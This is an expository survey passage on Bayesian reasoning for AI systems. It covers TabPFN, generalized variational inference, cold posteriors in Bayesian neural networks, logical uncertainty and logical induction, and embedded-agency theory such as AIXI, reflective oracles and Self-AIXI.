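TabPFN does not always save computing time. *Tydra* (2026) notes that its main operation takes time proportional to the square of the number of rows, so with ten times as many rows, that operation takes about a hundred times as long. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that an ordinary model, once fitted, can make predictions faster, because TabPFN has to process the dataset as part of making its predictions.

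These benchmarks measure accuracy, not closeness to a posterior. They suggest that the simulator's tables are enough like real ones to be useful. *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls the prior the central modelling assumption of a PFN. A person still writes the prior, but now as a program that generates data.

### Three assumptions that large networks break

A PFN imitates a calculation over hypotheses that come from outside the network. In a Bayesian neural network, the hypotheses are the possible settings of the network's own weights. The network starts with a prior over these settings and predicts by averaging the outputs of all of them, counting each output in proportion to the posterior probability of its setting.

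*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) examines three assumptions of traditional Bayesian inference: that the prior expresses real beliefs, that the likelihood is correct, and that there is enough computing power to find the posterior. All three are doubtful for a large neural network.

Nobody has beliefs about the individual weights of a neural network, so designers usually give every weight the same prior, a bell curve around zero. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew networks from such a prior and showed them photographs from ten classes. A typical network put most of the photographs in the same few classes, whatever they showed, so the prior doesn't match what anyone believes about photographs. This mismatch may do less harm than it seems to. Izmailov and colleagues tried three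 differently shaped priors on a task with film reviews and got accuracies of 86.3% to 86.9%. They argue that the network's architecture matters more than the prior over its weights.

The likelihood is doubtful because engineers use training methods that don't correspond to one. In data augmentation, for example, they add flipped and cropped copies of each training image. Counting ten copies as ten independent observations makes the network overconfident, but counting them as one ignores that a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat. As for computing power, no formula gives the average over millions of weights, so every Bayesian neural network relies on an approximation.

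Knoblauch and colleagues start from the fact that Bayes' rule is the solution to an optimization problem. The posterior is the distribution q that minimizes

(expected loss under q) + (divergence of q from the prior),

provided that the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the divergence is KL and q can be any distribution. For the woman with the positive screening test, using natural logarithms, keeping her credence in cancer at 1% gives a total of 2.385 and raising it to 50% gives 2.871. The minimum is 2.322, at 9.2%, which is the answer Bayes' theorem gives.

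They then let the designer change each part, and call this approach the Rule of Three. A different loss can reduce the influence of outliers when the likelihood is wrong. A different divergence can make q depend less on a prior that nobody believes, and a smaller set of permitted distributions can make the problem manageable. Generalized variational inference is the version in which q must come from a simple family. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes a growing field of such "post-Bayesian" methods.

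Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that, on their view, standard variational inference is always preferable to other approximations of the Bayesian posterior. This depends on accepting their objective, which variational inference minimizes within the permitted set. Someone who wants to match the posterior's uncertainty might prefer a different approximation. The more flexible rule also gives designers more choices to make, and an agent that uses an unusual loss or divergence gives up conditionalization and the arguments for it.

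### Do Bayesian neural networks work?

Wenzel and colleagues asked whether the exact posterior would be worth having. They trained one network to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and another to judge whether film reviews were positive. They used a fast form of MCMC that looks at a small batch of data at each step, and varied a temperature T, sampling weights with probability proportional to

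(likelihood × prior)^(1/T).

At T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. At T = 0.1 every piece of evidence counts ten times, and so does the prior. For the coin that landed heads three times, with a uniform prior, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 4/5 to 31/32. Tempering for misspecification usually does the opposite, counting evidence less than once.

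The Bayesian posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Predictions improved when the temperature fell below 0.1 for the photographs and were best between about 0.01 and 0.2 for the reviews. Wenzel and colleagues called posteriors with T below 1 "cold posteriors". To check whether faulty sampling was to blame, they generated artificial data from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best. With their method, T = 1 did predict best, and the method's results agreed closely with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They suspected the prior, but changing its width did not remove the effect.

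Izmailov and colleagues then ran HMC itself, using all the data at every step, on a cluster of 512 specialized processors. On CIFAR-10 they collected 720 samples of the weights, each taking roughly an hour. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. They also tested the networks on images corrupted with effects such as noise.

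| Method | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One network with ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Fast approximate MCMC (SGLD) | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC was the most accurate method on normal images at a temperature of 1, which contradicts the claim that the Bayesian posterior is poor. But it was slightly worse than a single ordinary network on corrupted images, where many researchers had expected Bayesian methods to help most. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the success of Bayesian methods that need less computation on such images may indicate that these methods approximate the posterior badly.

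They attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation (flipping and cropping images), which their HMC runs did not use. When they reran the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. Wenzel and colleagues also report 92.2% for an ordinary network trained with augmentation, compared with 89.6% for HMC, though the two networks and training sets differed slightly. Augmentation takes very little computation compared with HMC's 60 million passes through the data.

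Augmentation doesn't fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites a study that built augmentation into a proper likelihood and still found the effect. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, attribute it to priors that overestimate how noisy the labels are. The labels in CIFAR-10 are so reliable that labelling the same image again would add almost no information, but the usual priors imply that each label could easily have been different. Lowering the temperature partly corrects this by giving each label more weight. For one kind of regression, Adlam and colleagues show that changing the temperature is exactly equivalent to changing the prior. The two aren't equivalent for classification, so there a cold posterior makes a correction that doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem.

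Even the HMC results may not show the true posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that separate runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted data, which suggests the runs had explored different regions.

Repeating this study for a large language model would be impractical. If HMC again took 100,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, a model that takes a month to train would need more than 8,000 years on the same computers. Work on Bayesian methods for very large networks must therefore rely on approximations that nobody can check against a long HMC run. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* still describes the limitations of Bayes' rule as especially relevant to large-scale deep learning.

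Wilson (2024), who also worked on the HMC study, defends the Bayesian approach in *How do we build a general intelligence?*. He argues that neural networks suit Bayesian averaging because many different settings of the weights give good solutions. He regards ordinary training as an approximate posterior that puts all its probability on one setting. On that definition, nearly every trained network is approximately Bayesian, including one that represents no uncertainty about its weights. The average of 50 networks supports his case better, because its predictions on normal images agreed with HMC's 91.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for variational inference.

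### Which guarantees survive approximation?

The theorem about Solomonoff's prior relies on a fixed limit on how much a Bayesian mixture's total penalty can exceed that of the true hypothesis. Suppose an approximation always gives the next observation at least 99% of the probability that the exact mixture gives it. This can add up to 0.0145 bits to the penalty on each observation, or 1,450 bits over 100,000 observations, so there is no longer a fixed limit. A fixed limit still holds if the errors shrink fast enough. For example, if the approximation's probability is too low by at most a fraction 1/t² at observation t, starting with the second, the extra penalties total at most one bit.

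A designer might accept a small permanent error, but the hardness results mean that no known fast method can guarantee even the 99% ratio on every Bayesian network. An approximation that drops hypotheses can do much worse. If an agent saves memory by considering only 100 hypotheses drawn from its prior, a true hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 has only about a 10% chance of being among them.

Some methods preserve consistency more easily than others. If an agent answers every question by counting the same set of samples, its probabilities obey the axioms, however bad the samples are. A PFN's probabilities might not, because the probability that two patients are both ill should be the same whichever patient the network predicts first, and training makes this only approximately true.

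A PFN's training also does little to determine its predictions on data that its simulator rarely produces. A network trained to imitate Laplace's rule on coins with a fixed bias would have had almost no training on sequences like the doubling coin's, so its predictions for them could be better than the rule's or much worse.

Some guarantees don't require an accurate posterior at all. Wilson gives one for any trained model that can be compressed to K bits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

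error on new data ≤ error on the training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. It doesn't matter how anyone found the model. If a model compresses to 10,000 bits and δ is 0.05, a million examples limit the extra error to about 6 percentage points, but with 10,000 examples the limit is 59 points, which is nearly useless. The new data must also come from the same source as the training data, so the guarantee would not have covered the corrupted images.

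## How should a system treat facts it could work out but has not?

A machine that approximates a posterior because the exact calculation would take too long is uncertain about the result of that calculation, even though it has all the information it needs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. The paper gives the example of a computer whose program you know. If its output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to look at the coin, whereas if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you could find the answer by thinking. Bayesian probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit.

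### Logical omniscience

The probability axioms imply that if A implies B, the credence in A can't be higher than the credence in B. Let D be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, it is provable, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent agent must then be at least as sure of D as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so its credence in D must be 1. If D is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the credence in D must be 0. Most people who haven't done the calculation would choose 0.1, which is incoherent in either case. This requirement assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

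An agent must also be omniscient to be safe from every Dutch book, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make a guaranteed profit from an agent with a credence of 0.1 in D. The philosopher Ellery Eells thought this requirement implausibly strong.

Savage saw in 1967 that the assumption causes trouble for decisions. To follow his theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the bet was worth. Suppose a ticket costs $12 and pays $100 if D is true. A machine with a credence of 0.1 in D expects to lose $2 if it buys the ticket without calculating the digit, so it would refuse. If it calculates the digit first and buys only if the digit is a 7, it expects to gain 0.1 × $88 = $8.80. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs $2 but not if it costs $20. A coherent agent can't reason this way because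 it is already certain about D, so it values every calculation at zero. Such a theory can't help a factory system decide whether to run another simulation before it shuts down a boiler.

### Einstein and Mercury's orbit

In November 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Physicists rightly became more confident in his theory, although nobody had observed anything new. In the eclipse example, the credence in the theory rose from P(H) to P(H) / P(E), where E was the bending of light. If E is instead a fact about Mercury's orbit that everyone already accepts, P(E) is 1 and the credence does not change.

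The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980 as an objection to Bayesian accounts of science. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey found it the most troubling of Glymour's objections and described it as a problem about new explanations of facts that are already common knowledge.

Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that his theory implies the orbit. Call this statement L. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.1 in the theory. A false theory could easily contradict the known orbit, which a true theory can't do, so the physicist might give L a probability of 0.3 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. Learning L then raises the credence to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09) = 0.25.

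Bas van Fraassen objected that this contradicts the axioms it relies on. If the theory implies the orbit, L is a logical truth, and the axioms required a credence of 1 in it all along. Garber had tried to avoid this by treating L as a statement with no internal structure, so that the axioms would apply to it as they do to "it is raining". Garber also added a rule that anyone certain of both the theory and L must be certain of the orbit.

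This makes the calculation consistent, but the symbol for "implies" then has only the meaning that the added rules give it. Adding more rules to make it behave like real implication leaves less room for uncertainty about which statements imply which. Garber's reasoner still has to recognize every statement that is true by the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone, and checking a long statement for this can be a very hard calculation.

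### Coherence as far as anyone has checked

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem of omniscience by 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. Roughly, such proposals require a reasoner to respect an implication only once it has proved it. Until then, it may have a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B even if A implies B. When it finds the proof, it has to change at least one of these credences.

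This allows thinking to change beliefs, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't determine what the credences should be before a proof is found. A reasoner could be almost certain, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9, and nobody would ever find a proof that made it change its mind.

Requiring coherence only in the long run doesn't help much either. A program could give every statement a credence of 0, list proofs, and raise each statement's credence to 1 when its proof appears. Every provable statement would eventually get the right credence, but the program would be useless for judging questions that are still open.

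### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is an attempt to define good credences for statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. It treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. The prices can change every day. A separate deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, the list might contain everything provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

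A trader is a rule that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day, based on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. The net cost of these trades is $2.47. Because 1 + 1 = 2, the holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader gains at least 53 cents.

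To judge a trader, the theory considers every way of labelling statements true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the published theorems true. Each labelling gives the trader a net worth:

net worth = cash + number of shares held in statements labelled true,

where shares sold count as negative. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount, on any day and under any allowed labelling, but can rise without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst possible position was a loss of $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, it gains 50 cents a day forever.

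A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books, since an opponent with unlimited computing power may still win. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the excluded strategies as having finite risk tolerance and earning unbounded profits.

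The labellings matter because some statements can never be proved or disproved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in each of two such statements, at 20 and 30 cents a share, and the deductive process then proves that at least one of them is true. The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10, although neither statement will ever be settled. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would estimate only whether statements are provable. With labellings, unprovable statements can have credences above zero, and the credences in a statement and its negation still add up to 1.

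### Building one

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. They start with a single trader whose orders must vary continuously with the prices. If it buys at a low price and sells at a high one, it does neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once, and the program finds suitable prices by trying one list of fractions after another. The search is approximate, but the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

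The program then combines all the efficient traders into one, adding more of them each day and limiting how much each can lose. Suppose that when shares in a statement are priced at p dollars, one trader orders 0.7 − p shares and another orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The combined order is 1.1 − 2p, which is zero at 55 cents, so the program sets that price and the two trade with each other. The combined trader is built so that it could exploit the market if any efficient trader could. The program prevents the combined trader from exploiting the market, so no efficient trader can exploit it either.

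Continuity also deals with the paradox in the statement "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. When traders' orders change continuously with the price, it settles so close to 50 cents that none of them can tell which side it is on.

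### What the criterion guarantees

For most of the guarantees, the proof shows that a trader could make unlimited money if the prices lacked the guaranteed property. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, for example, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time, so every price must converge. The final prices also obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

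The most distinctive guarantee is that a logical inductor learns to trust provable claims before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Anyone can confirm it for a particular input by running the program, which takes 1 day for the first input, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third, and so on. The nth claim, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on the nth input, is easy to write down. From some point on, a logical inductor gives the nth claim a price close to $1 by day n, long before the program has finished. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced claims and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

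If no efficient method can find a pattern, the inductor learns the frequency instead. For example, if remote digits of π are hard to predict, it gives a credence of about 0.1 to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

Calibration means that claims with a credence of 0.8 turn out true 80% of the time. A logical inductor achieves this in the long run if the share of true claims approaches a limit, but it may look badly calibrated otherwise. Suppose claims come in runs of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the claims in each run are all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A credence of 0.5 is reasonable for each new run, yet after a long run of true claims, most of the claims given that credence will have been true. The doubling coin also has growing runs, but it would be easier for a logical inductor because a fast program can predict every toss.

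### What it does not guarantee

None of these results guarantees good prices by any useful deadline. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could give nonsensical prices for its first trillion days and still qualify. The algorithm is also too slow to use because it searches through possible prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

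A logical inductor can also fail to learn a general law. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, the inductor will promptly become confident that it holds for each even number, but its credence in the conjecture itself will never approach 1. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can learn such laws while meeting some other basic requirements, including avoiding certainty about claims that nobody has proved or disproved.

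Logical induction doesn't solve Savage's problem either, because it has no method for deciding which questions deserve more thought or when a machine should stop calculating and act. It also doesn't provide a settled decision theory. A machine running a fixed program may need to work out what would happen if it chose an action that the program rules out, and it is unclear whether a logical inductor gives sensible answers to questions with contradictory premises. It is also unclear whether logical induction handles old evidence correctly. It can raise the probability of a theory after someone works out what the theory implies, but no theorem shows that the increase will be the right size.

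### Changing one's mind without new evidence

A logical inductor's credences can change because it has thought for longer, even if it has observed nothing. Conditionalization, by contrast, changes credences only when the reasoner learns a statement E. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski interprets logical induction through a philosophy that Richard Jeffrey developed for other reasons. Logical induction and Jeffrey's philosophy both treat credences as measures of a reasoner's own confidence, but neither requires every rational change to come from conditionalizing on an observation.

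Jeffrey used the example of a record of someone reading Shakespeare. A listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a credence of about 0.5. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes 90% confident that it is Gielgud. The sound justifies this change, but the listener couldn't write or even recognize a sentence that describes the sound, and so has nothing to conditionalize on.

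A machine could conditionalize on the stored recording. Demski thinks longer thinking is a better reason to accept Jeffrey's view, and can't imagine being very interested in the view otherwise. He argues that the Dutch book argument for conditionalization doesn't apply to such thinking, because it depends on a plan that the bookmaker can discover. For example, someone shown a convincing solution to a famous open problem in mathematics may have had no idea beforehand what they would conclude from it.

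A designer could object that a machine always updates by some formula, so its updates are predictable and the argument applies after all. Demski replies that a machine can know the formula without knowing its result, since it wouldn't need to calculate for an hour if it could already tell what it would believe afterward.

A reasoner's current credence should still equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.5 in a claim but expects that an hour's thinking will, on average, raise that credence to 0.7. A bookmaker pays the system 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The bookmaker also charges the system 70 cents for a promise to pay, in an hour, whatever the system then considers the ticket worth. After the hour, the bookmaker sells the ticket back at that price, uses the money to keep the promise, and has made 20 cents.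 Logical inductors meet a version of this constraint in the long run.

Credences must also settle down eventually. A conditionalizing agent's credences may not, since they can swing forever between two equally wrong hypotheses about a fair coin. Demski counts it as an advantage of radical probabilism that convergence doesn't require the truth to be among the hypotheses considered. The freedom to change one's mind doesn't extend to every change. A reasoner can trust the results of its own thinking without trusting the beliefs it would have after taking a mind-altering pill, which for a machine might be a fault that corrupts its memory.

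Changing credences by thinking still resembles Bayesian updating in one respect, because almost any change can be described afterwards as a response to evidence, with a suitable likelihood ratio chosen for every possibility. The only exception is raising a credence from zero. But this description is available only once the thinking is finished, so it can't guide the thinking. Jeffrey's philosophy also has no account of where the changes should come from. Logical induction has a detailed one, in which they come from a market. Demski had hoped that this work would lead to practical tools, such as a counterpart to Bayesian networks for beliefs that change with thinking time, but he had none to offer.

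## Can a system reason this way about a world that contains it?

A statistician who counts ravens is separate from her data, and her conclusion about the next raven doesn't change its colour. An AI system that runs a factory is part of the world it reasons about, and its computations run on hardware in that world. Its computer shares a power supply with the pumps, its actions change the readings it learns from, and its operators may run several copies of it. Theorists call such a system an embedded agent. The true process includes the agent's own reasoning, so the problem is realizable only if the hypothesis class contains a world in which a computer is working through that same class.

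### Why AIXI is a dualist

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise treats its actions as coming from outside the environment, so the programs it considers don't compute how it chooses them. They couldn't, because a computer can run each of them but can't carry out AIXI's own calculation. Critics call this design dualist or Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world.

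A dualist agent such as AIXI can misjudge actions that affect its own hardware, because its formula assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. Suppose a shortcut in the factory earns a reward of 1 today but damages the agent's processor, so that the agent takes the worst action every day after that. A safer method earns 0.9 today and does no damage. On each later day, the best action earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Over ten days, AIXI values the shortcut at 1 + 9 = 10 and the safer method at 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, so it takes the shortcut and ends up with 1. It makes this mistake even if its model of everything outside the processor is correct.

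Nobody can build AIXI itself, but *The Problem with AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that its approximations would have the same flaw. They would be physical objects, and their surroundings could alter them in invisible and sometimes drastic ways. A defender could reply that an approximation might learn to avoid the shortcut, since a program can predict that low rewards will follow it without explaining why. But the machine would probably have to damage itself a few times first.

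### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct repair. A percept is an observation together with a reward. They write the agent's whole history as one string, in which actions and percepts alternate, and apply the universal prior M to all of it. The resulting agent, joint AIXI, gives the next percept the probability

M(history, action, percept) / M(history, action)

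and otherwise plans much as AIXI does.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has equal credence in two hypotheses, and the first gives a probability of 0.9 that it will pull the left lever, while the second gives 0.1. When it pulls the left lever, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, before any reward arrives. The same action would not change AIXI's credences, because AIXI's hypotheses don't predict its actions.

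However, joint AIXI picks the best action rather than drawing one from M. No program in the mixture can perform the calculation this requires, so the agent's prior is misspecified about its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Their test environment copies each action, which is 0 or 1, into the reward. A typical history is 00 11 11 00, and a person would soon notice the pattern. Using a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some sequences of actions, M never settles on the pattern. However long the history gets, the probability M gives the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1, and the probability it gives the whole record of rewards shrinks towards zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this problem because it includes "copy the action" as a hypothesis and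 takes the actions as given, so the probability it gives the whole record never falls below a fixed positive number.

No program can generate one of these bad sequences. If one could, a slightly longer program would print the whole history, and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee that M's predictions converge.

Rescaling M to make up for the programs that stop printing solves the problem for deterministic environments. If M gives 0.70 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, rescaling raises the correct one to 0.70/0.71, or about 0.986. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after rescaling, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every computable deterministic environment that keeps running, whatever the actions are. It follows that on the bad sequences, M keeps giving some probability to the history ending, not to the wrong reward.

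Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, such as a lever that gives a reward 70% of the time, but the question is open. The proof also sets no limit on how long learning takes. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce a bad sequence, so researchers have not shown that it fails in practice.

### Agents that model one another

An agent faces a similar difficulty when its world contains other agents as capable as itself. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the rules of a game and repeat it forever. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and chooses the best reply to it. Kalai and Lehrer said that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some probability to the strategies the others really use. If every player's prior does, play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.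 In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how easily a small class stops containing these replies. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 should start in round 9, and the class includes a strategy that does so.

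If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains every strategy a player might want to use. A player who has defected in round 9 may now want to cooperate again, to find out whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will return to cooperation, but no strategy in the class does this.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that larger classes face a general obstacle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize his result as four conditions that no class can meet together in certain repeated games:

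- Each player learns to predict the other.
- If a strategy is in the class, so are simple variations of it, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
- For every strategy that randomizes, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher plays a deterministic strategy. By the second condition, the class contains an opponent that works out the matcher's next move and shows the other side, so the matcher loses every round. But a matcher who had learned to predict this opponent would win every round, so the original strategy was not a nearly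 best reply.

The players can't get around this by running each other's programs either, because the matcher's program would simulate the opponent's, which would simulate the matcher's, and neither would ever finish.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that avoids this circularity. In computer science, an oracle is a device that answers questions no program can answer by itself. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. It must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random. The program may itself call the oracle.

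Leike and colleagues describe a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2. Since neither output is then more likely, both answers are permitted. Logical induction handles the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" in a similar way.

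Some programs run forever on some inputs, so the probabilities of their outputs can add up to less than one. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, which gives every program a complete probability distribution. Leike and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can follow. This class contains every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable priors over the class itself. Nachbar's result does not apply to it because it violates his third condition, since it contains randomizing strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who use such priors in a known repeated game satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up showing each side about half the time.

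This balance is easily upset, because a rational player randomizes only if both options have exactly the same expected value. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that tiny random changes to the rewards almost always destroy this equality, and that the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary changes like these, and that the oracle can influence the players' predictions enough to make the values equal. This reply works within the theory, but physical machines have no such oracle.

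Players who don't know the game may fail to reach equilibrium even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second wins a third of the rounds and could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. But if both have dogmatic priors, under which any change of policy would probably bring zero reward forever, neither ever experiments. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem and converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game, but they have to try actions that may be harmful.

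Reflective oracles also require unbounded computation. Some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can print guesses that eventually settle near the right answer, but no general method can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter still consider this a better basis for approximation than the original AIXI, which may be further from computable. But they call the need for unbounded computation a serious weakness, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Infra-Bayesianism instead lets a hypothesis leave out whatever the agent can't compute.

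The theory also requires all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also learn to predict its own future behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. Self-AIXI chooses the best current action, assuming it will later act as it predicts, instead of searching through every plan as AIXI does.

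In the two-lever problem with two pulls remaining, AIXI valued starting on the right at 1.015 and starting on the left at 0.95. Suppose Self-AIXI has always pulled levers at random and expects to do so again. It values starting on the right at 0.975 and on the left at 0.925. It makes the same choice as AIXI, but its values are lower because it doesn't expect to use what the first pull reveals. As it sees itself choosing well, its predictions of its own choices should improve and these values should rise. Such an agent could also predict that it will choose badly after damage to its processor, if its hypotheses about its policy allow for this.

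Catt and colleagues claim to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. The proof assumes that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes its actual policy, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the original paper constructs no such class. Reflective oracles provide one. The proof also needs a technical condition on how Self-AIXI behaves in situations its policy would not lead to. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that any combination of classes meets this condition. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise proves that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's only "under suitable conditions".

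Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent's policy and environment as independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Each hypothesis is a universe that contains the agent, its environment and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions and percepts together, so its choices can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

The universal prior favors such reasoning because similar agents take less code to describe together. Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to specify one agent. It might need only 1,010 bits for two copies of that agent, but 2,000 for two unrelated ones. One of the framework's theorems is that under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

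The effect on behaviour is clearest when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Let q be the agent's credence that the copy will make the same choice as it does. With the payoffs above, the expected rewards are

cooperate: 3q

defect: 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. It recommends cooperation if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 95%, the expected value of cooperation is 2.85 and that of defection is 1.20. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. It recommends defection, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's and defection yields at least 1 more whatever the copy does. Supporters of the two theories can agree on every credence, so conditionalization can't settle their dispute.

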